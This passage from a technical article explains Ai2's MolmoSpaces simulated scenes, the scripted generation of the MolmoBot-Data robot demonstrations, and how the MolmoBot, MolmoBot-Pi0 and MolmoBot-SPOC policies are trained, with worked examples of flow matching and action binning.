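- Stability: the simulation continues, and the program removes any object that keeps jittering.
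- Intersection: where two objects collide, the program removes the loose one, or the smaller one if both are loose.
- Lifting: a force pulls each loose object upwards. The program removes an object that rises less than 5 cm and sits inside another.
- Articulation: a force opens or closes each joint. If the joint moves through less than 70% of its range, the program removes loose objects that are in the way.

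Ai2's launch post gives looser limits of 2 cm and 60%, perhaps from an earlier round of testing. The paper reports these pass rates in MuJoCo, in per cent:

| Set | Stability | Intersection | Lifting | Articulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made rooms | 100.0 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| ProcTHOR houses | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 97.4 |
| ProcTHOR houses with downloaded objects | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 93.7 |
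| Language-model scenes | 94.9 | 93.7 | 99.6 | 65.2 |

Kim and colleagues write that more than 95% of scenes pass, which is true of most of the table. The exception is articulation in the language-model scenes, where the pass rate is 65.2% (the paper's text says 63%). These scenes make up almost half the library, so the articulation pass rate for all scenes together is only about 80%.

The team inspected the failed scenes by hand and attributed most failures to the room layouts, finding little sign of a fault in the physics. The program had positioned large furniture to keep the paths between doors clear and leave many small objects within reach, but it had not ensured that every cupboard had space to open. Removing loose objects helps when a box blocks a drawer, but not when a cabinet door hits a wall or a sofa.

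The language-model scenes therefore provide a good variety of surroundings and small objects but are less useful for practice with doors and drawers. Ai2 preferred the hand-made rooms for testing whether a robot can open and close household fixtures, because their kitchens have many cabinets and drawers.

### Three simulators, with most of the tools in one

Kim and colleagues call the library "simulator-agnostic". Its scenes and objects are available in MuJoCo's own file format and in USD, a format that NVIDIA's Isaac Sim can open. A separate loader brings them into ManiSkill, a simulator designed to run on graphics processors.

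In the project's code documentation, Kim and colleagues state that generating data and running MolmoSpaces-Bench, the library's benchmark, work only in MuJoCo. Researchers who prefer Isaac Sim or ManiSkill can use the rooms but have to build much of the rest themselves. The loader's documentation, *MolmoSpaces-ManiSkill* (2026), also describes the package as "still experimental".

Physics can also differ between simulators. The team repeated the stability test in Isaac Sim on up to 1,000 scenes from each set, and between 92.5% and 95.9% passed. The hand-made rooms, which had all passed in MuJoCo, had the lowest rate. This is a good result for scenes that the team had cleaned up in another program, but it only shows that the objects stay in place. The published Isaac Sim results don't include lifting or opening anything.

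### Stiff cloth and solid food

Every object that a robot can move in MolmoSpaces is either one rigid body or several rigid parts connected by joints. The library includes food such as bananas, loaves and cheeseburgers, which a robot can carry but can't slice or squash. A robot can tip a jug, but nothing pours out. The grasp tests include a cloth, which keeps its shape when the gripper lifts it.

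This limits more ambitious jobs. The library's task generator uses a language model to break an instruction into simple steps. In the paper's example, the steps for "make a salad" are putting a tomato in a bowl, opening the fridge and putting lettuce in the bowl, with no washing or cutting.

Deshpande and colleagues hope that better physics engines, or simulators that generate their scenes with AI, will eventually make soft objects practical to simulate. Until then, a policy trained only on these scenes is not trained to fold laundry or pour a drink.

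### Size compared with other libraries

RoboCasa and BEHAVIOR-1K are two of the best-known simulation libraries for household robots. Ai2 compiled the figures below for its own paper.

| | MolmoSpaces | RoboCasa | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 232,000 | 120 | 50 |
| Objects | 130,000 | 2,509 | 9,318 |
| Kinds of object | 2,800 | 153 | 1,949 |
| Tasks | 8 | 100 | 1,000 |

MolmoSpaces has nearly 2,000 times as many scenes as RoboCasa, mostly because it generates rooms automatically. Both have 120 hand-made rooms. MolmoSpaces' lead over BEHAVIOR-1K is also much smaller in the number of object types than in the total number of objects. The RoboCasa figures are for the original 2024 version, although Kim and colleagues also cite a newer one, RoboCasa365.

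The task counts are hard to compare because many projects count each combination of action and object as a separate task. Counted that way, MolmoSpaces would have thousands of tasks from "pick up" alone, since it has 2,800 kinds of object. BEHAVIOR-1K still covers a wider range of household activities, and its simulator can handle cloth and liquids.

Ai2 compared MolmoSpaces with 11 other simulation projects and reports that none of them comes with ready-made grasps for its objects. The grasps in MolmoSpaces may matter more for MolmoBot than the number of rooms, because the program that produced MolmoBot's demonstrations looks up a grasp before it moves the arm.

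## Generating 1.7 million demonstrations by program (March 2026)

In MolmoBot-Engine, a script performs the demonstrations. It is given the position of every object, so it can calculate how to pick up a mug without any training. The recordings must show enough for a policy to learn the same task from images.

An episode is one attempt at a task, such as putting a mug in a bowl with the simulated FR3 arm. Each successful episode becomes a demonstration.

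### Setting up the room

The program starts with a finished scene from MolmoSpaces. It leaves the walls, furniture and fixed objects in place and adds a mug, a bowl and perhaps some distracting objects at random positions and orientations within the arm's reach. Deshpande and colleagues limited containers to 50 cm in length and width and 15 cm in height, and the mug has to be narrower than the bowl. The program uses the labels in MolmoSpaces to choose containers that suit the task.

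The program also varies the number, position, brightness, colour and shadows of the lights. It uses both point lights and directional light, which resembles sunlight. The number of lights ranges from one to a maximum that the paper gives only as "N". The program also gives surfaces new textures, some computer-generated and some based on real materials.

The program also varies friction, mass and joint damping, which is how strongly a hinge resists movement. By default, Ai2's published code changes an object's friction and mass by up to 10%, so a mug with a friction coefficient of 0.4 would stay between 0.36 and 0.44, which doesn't cover the same mug when wet. Ai2 may have used other values for the released data. If it kept the defaults, each object's physical properties varied only mildly, and much less than in OpenAI's Rubik's Cube project. The policy would then have to get most of its experience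 of different weights and surfaces from the thousands of different objects.

The arm doesn't always start in the same position either. If $q_{0,i}$ is the usual starting angle of joint $i$, the program draws the actual angle $q_i$ as

$$q_i = q_{0,i} + \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim U(-r_i,\ r_i)$$

The limit $r_i$ increases from the base of the arm to the wrist, because a turn near the base moves the gripper much farther than the same turn at the wrist. Deshpande and colleagues chose limits that keep the gripper within 10 cm of its usual starting point. In some pick-and-place episodes, the robot also stands at a random height instead of on its standard 58 cm pedestal.

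Five simulated cameras record each FR3 episode. One is on the wrist, one is at a nearly fixed position by the robot's shoulder, and three stand freely around the workspace. Ai2 trained its FR3 policies on the wrist camera and one free camera, and recorded the other views for future work.

| Setting (FR3) | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting joint angles | ±1.4° at the base, rising to ±10° at the last joint |
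| Friction and mass (default in the code) | ±10% |
| Wrist camera position | ±1.5 cm sideways, ±0.5 cm vertically, ±2 cm in depth |
| Wrist camera angle | ±8° roll, ±4° in the other two directions |
| Wrist camera field of view | 48° to 56° |
| Free camera distance from the workspace centre | 20 to 80 cm |
| Free camera height above the workspace | 5 to 60 cm |
| Free camera direction | anywhere in a full circle |
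| Free camera aim | within 10 cm of the workspace centre |
| Free camera field of view | 64° to 72° |

The wrist camera needs only small changes because it is fixed to the gripper, and different laboratories will mount it in nearly the same place. The free camera could stand almost anywhere in a real room.

If the mug, the bowl or the gripper is out of a free camera's view, the program draws a new camera position, up to 20 times. The script can find the mug without the camera, but a policy trained on a recording where the mug is hidden would learn to reach for something it couldn't see.

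### Choosing a grasp

The program loads the mug's stored grasps from MolmoSpaces and converts them to the mug's current position in the room. It also adds copies rotated by half a turn, since a gripper with two identical fingers can usually hold the mug either way.

It then ranks the candidates. In symbols, the cost of a grasp $g$ is a weighted sum of the form

$$C(g) = w_1 d_{\text{distance}} + w_2 d_{\text{rotation}} + w_3 d_{\text{vertical}} + w_4 d_{\text{centre}}$$

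The first two terms measure how far the gripper has to move and turn to reach the grasp. The third increases as the gripper tilts away from vertical, and the last is the distance between the grasp and the object's centre of mass. A grasp with a low total is easy to reach and less likely to let the mug twist as it rises.

The best-ranked grasp may still be impossible in this room, for example because a distracting object stands where a gripper finger has to go. The program places an invisible copy of the gripper at each of the top-ranked positions and checks for collisions, in batches of up to 128. It then checks whether the arm can reach the grasps that pass, using inverse kinematics to look for joint angles that give the gripper the required position and orientation. This second check is needed because Kim and colleagues had tested the stored grasps without an arm. The program uses the highest-ranked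 grasp that passes both checks.

### From pre-grasp to release

The script for putting a mug in a bowl has seven phases:

1. Pre-grasp: the gripper moves to a point a short way back from the mug, in line with the chosen grasp.
2. Grasp: it moves forward and closes.
3. Lift: it raises the mug.
4. Pre-place: it carries the mug to a point above the bowl.
5. Place: it lowers the mug and opens.
6. Post-place: it moves away from the bowl.
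7. Stow: the arm returns to its starting position.

For the FR3, the program calculates the joint angles at the end of each phase and fills in the angles between. Closing the gripper takes half a second and opening it a quarter of a second. The arm then waits a tenth of a second for the contact forces to settle.

If the mug slips out during the lift, the program detects that the gripper is empty, returns to the first phase and tries again from wherever the mug has landed. The program records both the slip and the recovery, so the policy later learns from examples of what to do after dropping something. If an episode needs more than three retries, the program ends and discards it.

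At the end, the program checks that the bowl supports at least half of the mug's weight and has not moved more than 10 cm or turned more than 45 degrees. The limits on the bowl's movement rule out demonstrations in which the arm shoves it across the table.

Two other FR3 tasks use the same phases. In one, the robot places an object beside another, leaving a gap of at most 5 cm. In the other, it must choose between two containers that differ only in colour. The simplest task, picking up an object, stops after the lift. It counts as a success once the object is at least 1 cm higher and only the robot supports it.

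The program saves only successful episodes. According to Deshpande and colleagues, the success rate ranges from about 25% for opening drawers and cabinets with the RB-Y1 to about 80% for picking up objects with the FR3. Discarding the rest takes few resources and keeps failed attempts out of the training data, but it also biases the data towards objects and positions the script can handle. A mug wedged behind a kettle is less likely to appear in a demonstration than one standing alone, although the wedged mug is harder for a policy and may need more examples.

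### Deliberate errors

The program also adds small random errors to the script's commands. Let $\Delta x$ be the movement of the gripper that a command would cause. The program draws the position error from a bell curve with standard deviation

$$\sigma = 0.1\,\lVert \Delta x \rVert$$

and cuts it off at 2 cm. If the command would move the gripper 5 cm, the standard deviation is 0.5 cm, so the gripper usually ends up within about a centimetre of where the script intended. The 2 cm limit is then four standard deviations away and almost never matters.

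A single command on the FR3 lasts a fifteenth of a second, so moving 5 cm per command would mean a fast 75 cm per second. At 15 cm per second, each command covers 1 cm and the standard deviation is 1 mm. Most errors in the recordings are therefore probably a few millimetres or less.

The arm takes commands as joint angles, so the program has to convert the error from gripper position to joints. It uses the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that converts small changes in the joint angles into movements of the gripper, and solves

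$$J\,\varepsilon_q = \varepsilon$$

for the joint errors $\varepsilon_q$ that come closest to producing the chosen gripper error $\varepsilon$. The gripper's orientation gets an error too, but a much smaller one.

Deshpande and colleagues added this noise so that policies would not overfit to replaying exact movements. Without it, the recordings would show only the script's exact paths, and a policy that drifted a centimetre to one side would have no demonstration of that situation to draw on, which is the known weakness of behaviour cloning. With noise, the arm is often slightly off the path. The script's next target is still on the path, so the next movement brings the arm back, and the recordings include many small corrections. Retries add examples of recovering from larger mistakes.

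The noise grows with the size of the movement, so the gripper stays still while its fingers close, and short movements near the mug are barely altered. Noise of a fixed size would have disturbed both as much as the long reach across the table, and would probably have ruined many grasps.

### Doors and drawers

Opening things has four phases: pre-grasp, grasp, articulate and post-articulate. The third phase is the new part. Once the gripper holds a handle, it can no longer move freely, because a hinged door carries the handle along an arc. Let $h$ be the point on the hinge axis level with the handle, $p_0$ the place where the gripper took hold, and $R(\theta)$ a rotation by the angle $\theta$ about the hinge. The gripper then has to follow

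$$p(\theta) = h + R(\theta)\,(p_0 - h)$$

The program can calculate this path exactly because each door in MolmoSpaces comes with the position and axis of its hinge. The code in Ai2's *utils* divides the arc into ten steps by default and turns the gripper along with the door. A door counts as open at 67% of its range, which is about 60 degrees for a door that swings 90 degrees. If the handle is 70 cm from the hinge, the gripper travels about 73 cm, or roughly 7 cm per step. For a drawer, the path is a straight line along the slide, and the gripper keeps its orientation.

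The RB-Y1 has to follow such a path with 23 joints, counting the movements of its base. Six numbers specify the position and orientation of one hand, so the robot usually has infinitely many ways to place it correctly. Many of them are unusable, for example because an elbow would go through a wall or the base would block the door's swing.

Ai2 planned the robot's movements with cuRobo, a program that runs on a graphics processor. CuRobo first searches for suitable joint angles from 64 starting guesses, then works out a path to them from four starting guesses, avoiding collisions, and smooths the result. It treats the robot as a collection of spheres to make the collision checks fast. In phases such as the approach to a handle, the planner tries several target positions at once, in up to four batches of four, and keeps the path with the least total joint movement. If the robot doesn't reach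 a point on its path in time, the planner replans from the robot's current position, up to five times per phase.

Ai2's *data_generation* settings give the robot 40 seconds to open a door, and the saved demonstrations average 19.6 seconds. The settings use only ProcTHOR houses by default, but the released door demonstrations come from 15,100 scenes, more than the 12,000 houses in MolmoSpaces' original ProcTHOR set. Ai2 therefore probably added scenes from another set, and other defaults in the code may also differ from what it used.

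The script failed most often on drawers, cabinets and similar fixtures. It succeeded about 25% of the time, so the 46,600 saved demonstrations would have taken some 190,000 attempts. Some of the failures may have occurred because many rooms leave little space in front of an open cabinet for a two-armed robot on a wheeled base.

The RB-Y1 demonstrations also include noise and random starting positions. The base has errors of up to 2 cm in position and 2.8 degrees in heading, and the head starts up to 11.4 degrees from its usual direction.

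### Instructions that fit only one object

A demonstration also needs an instruction. "Put the mug in the bowl" works if there is one mug on the table, but with two mugs the policy would learn from an ambiguous instruction. "Put the blue mug in the bowl" solves this if the other mug is white.

The program therefore chooses its descriptions with CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. The candidates are short descriptions of one to five words from a language model, dictionary synonyms and the names of object categories. For a candidate description $e$ and the target object $t$, let $s(e,t)$ be CLIP's score. The program calculates how much better the description fits the target than the best-matching other object $o$:

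$$m(e) = s(e,t) - \max_{o \neq t} s(e,o)$$

It rejects a description if this margin is below 0.03 or if $s(e,t)$ is below 0.1. A description may thus fail because it fits another object almost as well, or because it doesn't fit the target in the first place. From the rest, the program draws at random with probability

$$P(e) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{m(e)}{0.02}\right)$$

This favours clear descriptions without always choosing the clearest. A description with a margin of 0.08 is about seven times as likely to be chosen as one with a margin of 0.04.

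Only objects on the same surface count as alternatives. If the robot faces a workbench with one mug on it, "the mug" is acceptable even when another mug stands elsewhere in the room. Deshpande and colleagues thought the robot should infer from the situation which objects an instruction could refer to.

MolmoBot-Data stores several acceptable descriptions for each object. Each time the training program uses an episode, it draws one description, favoring short ones, and inserts it into one of several sentence templates, so the same movement can appear with many different wordings. Instructions for doors are simpler and tell the robot to push or pull the door open, depending on where the robot starts.

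### What the dataset contains

| Robot | Task | Demonstrations | Scenes | Average length | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR3 | Pick up | 781,800 | 73,200 | 4.8 s | 1,042 |
| FR3 | Pick and place | 554,200 | 61,600 | 17.1 s | 2,638 |
| FR3 | Place next to an object | 182,700 | 44,900 | 20.1 s | 1,022 |
| FR3 | Place by colour | 28,600 | 5,300 | 17.4 s | 138 |
| RB-Y1 | Open a door | 79,000 | 15,100 | 19.6 s | 429 |
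| RB-Y1 | Pick up | 62,300 | 28,000 | 10.7 s | 184 |
| RB-Y1 | Open a drawer, cabinet or similar | 46,600 | 10,500 | 14.8 s | 192 |
| RB-Y1 | Pick and place | 14,800 | 9,300 | 14.0 s | 58 |
| Both | All | 1.7 million | 94,200 | 11.7 s | 5,704 |

The RB-Y1 accounts for about 12% of the demonstrations and 15% of the hours. It has only 58 hours of pick-and-place, compared with 2,638 for the FR3, so MolmoBot-Data mainly covers a fixed arm at a table. Picking up objects with the FR3 makes up 45% of the demonstrations across both robots but only 18% of the hours, because lifting an object takes less than five seconds.

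Ai2 counts each row as a separate task type, for a total of eight. Two tasks appear twice, once for each robot, so there are six distinct tasks.

The project page advertises more than 11,000 objects and more than 9,000 "receptacles". About 9,000 of these receptacles are objects that only mark a spot in the task of placing one object next to another, not containers. The FR3's ordinary pick-and-place demonstrations used about 7,000 objects and 494 containers. The drawers, cabinets and similar fixtures used for the RB-Y1 come from only 217 models, because MolmoSpaces has few objects with working joints.

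MolmoBot-Data is large, but it doesn't have the most hours of any dataset of its kind. Deshpande and colleagues list 7,433 hours for InternData-A1, the synthetic dataset from November 2025, and 2,976 for AgiBot-World, a collection of real demonstrations. MolmoBot-Data stands out for its 94,200 scenes, compared with 227 for InternData-A1 and 564 for DROID. Its FR3 part has about 4,840 hours, less than half of the 10,000 hours or more of real recordings used to train π0.5-DROID, so if MolmoBot is the better policy, the reason can't simply be more hours of robot data.

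Each recording also contains information that a real robot could not easily provide, such as the exact positions of the objects, the script's current phase and the number of retries. The recordings include depth images for some cameras, but Ai2 didn't train on those. The dataset takes up about 12 terabytes.

### What it cost

Ai2 generated the data on 100 NVIDIA A100 graphics processors (GPUs) in about 6,500 GPU-hours, or about 65 hours if all 100 ran at once. The program produced an average of 260 successful episodes per GPU-hour, with a peak of 660. It spent about half of the time setting up scenes and choosing tasks, so simulating the episodes faster could have cut the total by at most about half.

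Deshpande and colleagues compare this with a person who steers a robot. Their figure for the person comes from ALOHA, a teleoperation system with two arms, and assumes that an hour of work yields a third of an hour of usable data. The rest goes on resetting the scene and on mistakes. The comparison is then

$$\frac{5{,}704 \text{ robot-hours}}{6{,}500 \text{ GPU-hours}} \approx 0.88, \qquad \frac{0.88}{1/3} \approx 2.6$$

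One GPU thus produces data about 2.6 times as fast as one person. At the human rate, one operator would need about 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work, to collect a dataset of this length.

The first version of the paper gave more favourable figures of 1.8 million episodes, 4,500 GPU-hours and nearly four times the speed of a person. The number of episodes actually fell only slightly, since the table rows add up to 1.77 million in the first version and 1.75 million in the revision. Nearly all of that difference comes from about 20,000 fewer door demonstrations. The speed advantage shrank because the number of GPU-hours rose.

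The first version also gave a rate of 1,024 episodes per GPU-hour, which AI News repeated in *Ai2 building physical AI with virtual simulation data*. At that rate, 1.8 million episodes would have taken fewer than 1,800 GPU-hours, which didn't match the paper's own total. The rate may have included failed episodes or applied only to a short period at full speed.

The factor of 2.6 probably understates how much cheaper simulation is. Deshpande and colleagues estimate that generating an hour of robot data in simulation costs $2 to $5 at ordinary cloud prices, or $11,000 to $29,000 for the whole dataset. A human operator has to work three hours for each hour of data, and also needs a robot and a room.

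However, the comparison leaves out the work of building the system. Researchers had to create MolmoSpaces, compute its grasps, and write and debug a script for every task before the first GPU-hour in the comparison. Ai2 has released MolmoBot-Engine as part of the MolmoSpaces code, so other laboratories can avoid much of this work for similar tasks, but they would need a new script for a new kind of task. For example, MolmoBot-Engine has no script for folding and no towel that bends, while a person with a hand controller can start recording how to fold a towel the same afternoon.

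The comparison also treats an hour of simulated data as equal to an hour of real data. The simulated hour covers many more rooms, but its physics is only approximate. The speed of data collection doesn't measure how much a policy learns from an hour of each.

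## Three policies trained on the same data (March 2026)

Ai2 used MolmoBot-Data to train three kinds of policy, all by behaviour cloning. The main one, MolmoBot, builds on Ai2's model for images and text. MolmoBot-Pi0 copies the architecture of Physical Intelligence's π0, so differences in their performance reflect the training data more than the design. MolmoBot-SPOC is far smaller and suits robots that must run their policy on a modest on-board computer.

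### From camera images to tokens

MolmoBot consists of an image encoder, a language model and an action head. The encoder and the language model come from Molmo2-4B, the version of Molmo2 with about four billion parameters. Ai2 added the action head.

The encoder, SigLIP2, divides an image into small square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that describes it. A further step merges each two-by-two block of patches, which leaves 192 tokens per image, or 384 at each moment for an FR3 policy with two cameras. The language model processes these together with the words of the instruction through attention, a calculation that updates each token with information from other tokens, more from some than from others. For example, the model can add information from the patches that show yellow peel to the word "banana".

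Ai2 froze the encoder and trained only the language model and the action head. The encoder, SigLIP2, had learned from real photographs, and further training on rendered images could have made it depend on quirks of the renderer, such as unusually clean edges, that no real camera reproduces. Deshpande and colleagues give this reason for freezing the encoder in MolmoBot-Pi0, and it presumably holds for MolmoBot too. Some risk remains because the language model still trained on rendered scenes. The paper calls MolmoBot's whole backbone "frozen" at one point, but this contradicts its account of the training.

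MolmoBot-Img uses only the current images, which don't show whether the arm is moving or whether a mug has just slipped. The main MolmoBot policy also receives the images from eight steps earlier, about half a second on the FR3, and another version adds those from 16 steps earlier. The arm carries out eight actions between predictions, so the images from eight steps earlier are the ones the policy used for its previous prediction. One past frame per camera doubles the number of image tokens to 768, and two raise it to 1,152.

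A user can also give the target object's coordinates in the image, which the program inserts into the instruction. This could help with objects that are hard to describe in a few words.

### An action head linked to every layer

The language model transforms its tokens in a series of layers. In such networks, early layers tend to keep more detail about edges and positions, while later layers hold more about what things are and how they relate to the instruction. A simple action head would use only the last layer's output, which might identify the mug the instruction refers to but lack some detail about the exact position of its handle.

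MolmoBot's action head is a diffusion transformer, a type of network that other researchers developed for generating images. It has as many layers as the language model, and each layer uses attention to draw on the language model layer at the same depth. The head's token vectors differ in length from the language model's, so there is a small conversion step between each pair of matching layers.

The current joint angles bypass the language model. A one-layer network converts them to the same format, and the program appends the result to the tokens that the action head uses at every layer. The joint angles give the action head the arm's exact position even when the elbow hides the gripper from the free camera.

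An action for the FR3 has eight numbers, one for each of the seven joints and one for the gripper, so the head produces 128 numbers for a chunk of 16 actions.

### Flow matching

Training the head to output the 128 numbers directly, by minimising the squared difference from the demonstration, goes wrong when the same situation allows more than one good movement. If the arm reaches around a kettle to the left in half of the demonstrations and to the right in the other half, the prediction with the smallest average error is a movement straight into the kettle.

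*ACG* (2025), a paper on making robot movements more coherent, describes flow matching as a way to capture the variety in human demonstrations. Scripted demonstrations also vary. MolmoBot-Engine always uses the best-ranked feasible grasp, but turning a mug slightly can change which grasp ranks best, so two nearly identical images may be paired with quite different movements.

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into a plausible action in small steps. Let $A$ be the demonstrated action and let $\varepsilon$ be noise, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The training program picks a time $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

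$$x_\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated action. In between, $x_\tau$ moves along a straight line from $\varepsilon$ to $A$, and its velocity is always $A - \varepsilon$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the time and the observation $o$, which stands for the images, the instruction and the joint angles. It learns to predict the velocity:

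$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\rVert^2$$

Take a single joint, with $A = 0.30$, $\varepsilon = -0.50$ and $\tau = 0.4$. The input is

$$0.4 \times 0.30 + 0.6 \times (-0.50) = -0.18$$

and the target is $0.30 - (-0.50) = 0.80$. Moving at this velocity for the remaining 0.6 adds 0.48, and $-0.18 + 0.48 = 0.30$, the demonstrated action. (*π0* prints the target the other way round, as $\varepsilon - A$, but its own formula for generating actions only works with $A - \varepsilon$.)

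On a real robot there is no demonstrated action to mix in. The program starts from pure noise at $\tau = 0$, has the network predict a velocity, moves a short distance and repeats:

$$x_{\tau+\delta} = x_\tau + \delta\, v_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, o)$$

π0 takes ten steps with $\delta = 0.1$. If every prediction in the example were exactly right, each step would move the joint by 0.08, and ten steps would take it from $-0.50$ to 0.30.

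The predictions can't all be exactly right, because the same input can result from many combinations of action and noise. The network learns the average velocity over these combinations. Suppose that in one situation half of the demonstrations have $A = 0.30$ (left of the kettle) and half have $A = -0.30$ (right of it). At $\tau = 0$ the input contains no information about $A$, so the best prediction is the average action, 0, minus the noise. A single large step from there would end at 0 and hit the kettle.

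Small steps avoid this, because the input gradually makes one of the two movements more likely. At $\tau = 0.4$, an input of 0.10 makes the left-hand movement only 52% likely. At $\tau = 0.8$, an input of 0.20 makes it 92% likely, and the predicted velocity now points towards it. The starting noise thus determines which way the arm goes. The network processes all 128 numbers of a chunk together, so the joints can all follow the same movement.

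When Physical Intelligence timed π0 on a consumer graphics card with three camera images, processing the images and the instruction took 46 milliseconds, and the ten flow-matching steps took another 27. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's most recent actions instead of from noise, partly to reduce the delay from these steps.

### Eight noise levels for each example

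A single step of π0's action part takes less than 3 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time needed to process the images and the instruction. MolmoBot's action head also takes much less compute than its backbone, so during training Ai2 ran the backbone once per example, then drew eight values of $\tau$ and trained the action head on all eight mixtures in parallel.

With the same action and noise as before, $\tau = 0.1$ gives an input of $-0.42$ and $\tau = 0.9$ gives 0.22, while the target stays at 0.80. The first input is mostly noise, so the network has to rely on the images to predict where the joint should go. The second is close to the action and mainly needs a small correction. Training on both takes little extra compute, because the program has already done the compute-heavy part. Deshpande and colleagues also tried one, two and four values of $\tau$, and used eight for the final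 policies.

### The training recipe

Each training example contains the images, joint angles and instruction from one moment in a recording, plus the 16 actions that follow. Each training step used 1,024 examples, for a total of 8,192 flow-matching exercises. MolmoBot-Img for the FR3 trained for 200,000 steps. The versions with past frames started from the finished MolmoBot-Img and trained for another 50,000 steps, so the extra training may explain some of any difference in performance. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, was 0.00001 after a short warm-up.

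In 200,000 steps, the program draws about 205 million examples. The FR3 recordings contain about 260 million moments, so most of them came up less than once on average. Ai2 didn't draw from the tasks in proportion to their length, however:

| FR3 task | Share of recorded hours | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 21.5% | 20% |
| Pick and place | 54.5% | 45% |
| Place next to an object | 21.1% | 20% |
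| Place by colour | 2.9% | 15% |

Choosing between two containers by colour made up a far larger share of training than of the recordings, and the policy trained on each moment of those episodes about four times. Deshpande and colleagues wanted the policy to pay attention to colour words, which matter little in most of the other recordings. The pick-and-place training data comes mostly from episodes in which the robot stands at a random height, because real tables vary in height.

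The program also drew moments from retries three times as often as ordinary moments within a recording, and moments from successful grasps and from the end of a task twice as often. A 17-second demonstration has about 255 moments. If 20 of them belong to a retry, tripling their weight raises their share from 8% to 20%, leaving aside the other weights. Recovering from a failed grasp takes up little of a typical recording, so the extra weight gives the policy more practice at it. Ai2 gave endings extra weight to stop policies from picking the object up again after putting it in the right place.

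The training program also randomly changed the images' colours, blurred them, sharpened or softened them, reduced the number of colour shades or removed colour altogether, each with its own probability. These alterations extended domain randomization beyond the simulator's random lighting and textures to the camera's focus and colour balance, without requiring new simulation. For the RB-Y1's wide-angle head camera, the program also varied the fisheye distortion from frame to frame. It varied the wording of the instructions too, by sampling a description and a sentence template each time it used an episode.

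Ai2 trained the RB-Y1 policies for 100,000 steps. The general policy drew 30% of its examples from picking up objects, 30% from pick-and-place, 20% from doors, and 20% from drawers, cabinets and similar fixtures. A second policy trained only on doors. Because this robot has only 58 hours of pick-and-place recordings, the general policy saw each moment in them about a dozen times or more. It therefore had much less variety in its pick-and-place data than the FR3 policies.

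### MolmoBot-Pi0 as a controlled comparison

If MolmoBot beats π0, the reason could be Ai2's training data, MolmoBot's newer backbone or its action head. MolmoBot-Pi0 uses π0's architecture, so the backbone and action head can't explain a difference between those two models.

π0 starts from PaliGemma, an open model for images and text with three billion parameters. Physical Intelligence added a second, smaller set of about 300 million parameters for robot control, which it calls the action expert. Images and words go through PaliGemma's parameters, while joint angles and noisy actions go through the action expert's. The two sets exchange information only through attention, which they share at every layer. MolmoBot's layer-by-layer link between backbone and action head is therefore a variation on an existing idea.

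In π0, the joint angles can attend to the images and the instruction, and the noisy actions can attend to everything, but not the reverse. The results for the images, instruction and joint angles therefore stay the same across all ten flow-matching steps, so the program can store and reuse them. This restriction also keeps PaliGemma's inputs close to those in its earlier training, which had no joint angles or actions.

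π0 also departs from the original form of flow matching, which draws $\tau$ evenly between 0 and 1. Physical Intelligence draws noisy mixtures more often, with a probability density of approximately

$$p(\tau) \approx 1.5\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

About 65% of the values then fall below 0.5. Image generators often concentrate on middle values instead, on the theory that predicting the average image for a caption is fairly easy. A robot's camera images narrow down the right action much more than a caption narrows down an image, so Physical Intelligence expected that predicting even the average action would be hard and need more training. The noisiest mixtures provide that training because they contain almost no information about the action.

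Ai2 trained MolmoBot-Pi0 with openpi, Physical Intelligence's published code. The policy started from PaliGemma's parameters rather than π0's, so none of π0's robot training carried over. Training took 200,000 steps with 1,024 examples each, at five times MolmoBot's learning rate. Ai2 froze the image encoder, set the policy to output target joint angles, and otherwise kept the default settings.

In its release post, Ai2 describes the purpose of the comparison as "isolating the effect of synthetic vs. real-world data". π0 and MolmoBot-Pi0 use the same network and started from the same pretraining on real images, but their robot data differ in more than origin. Physical Intelligence's own recordings for π0 contain 903 million timesteps, 797 million of them from two-armed robots, and include tasks such as folding laundry and clearing tables. The version Ai2 tested had extra training on DROID.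 MolmoBot-Pi0 trained only on a single FR3 arm picking things up and putting them down, which was also the task in the test.

A win for MolmoBot-Pi0 could therefore come partly from this closer match between training and test. Real recordings with the same focus might also have helped π0, although nobody had collected them at close to this scale. The frozen encoder is another difference, and so is the length of training, since the full π0 model trained for 700,000 steps before any work on DROID. The comparison does show that π0's architecture can learn to control a real arm from simulated recordings alone. It is weaker evidence of how an hour of simulated data compares with an hour of equally well-chosen real data.

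### MolmoBot-SPOC, the small policy

MolmoBot-SPOC has 108 million trainable parameters, less than 3% of the number in Molmo2-4B. It adapts SPOC, Ai2's earlier policy for finding objects in buildings, and has no large language model. Ready-made SigLIP encoders turn the images and the instruction into tokens, and a small transformer predicts the actions from these tokens and the joint angles. The policy uses no past frames.

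In place of flow matching, MolmoBot-SPOC chooses each number in an action from 256 bins. The program first rescales the values so that nearly all of them lie between $-1$ and 1. If $q_{1}$ and $q_{99}$ are the values that cut off the lowest and highest 1% of the training data, an action value $a$ becomes

$$a' = 2\,\frac{a - q_{1}}{q_{99} - q_{1}} - 1$$

and anything outside the range moves to the nearest end. If $q_1$ is $-0.5$ and $q_{99}$ is 1.5, for example, 0.30 becomes $-0.2$. The program then sets the bin boundaries so that each bin holds about the same number of training values. Bins are narrow where a joint spends much of its time and wide elsewhere, so precision is highest for the most common movements.

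The network assigns a probability to each bin, and training penalises it by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct bin. The penalty is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 3.0 when $p$ is 0.05. The policy can give high probabilities to two separate bins, so it doesn't have to average two good movements for a single joint.

The original SPOC predicted its outputs one after another. MolmoBot-SPOC is faster because it predicts all 128 numbers of an FR3 chunk in one pass, but it chooses each number from a separate set of probabilities, regardless of what it chooses for the others. If the paths to the left and right of the kettle are equally likely, the policy could in principle combine a shoulder angle from one with an elbow angle from the other. Flow matching is less prone to this because it generates the whole chunk together over several steps.

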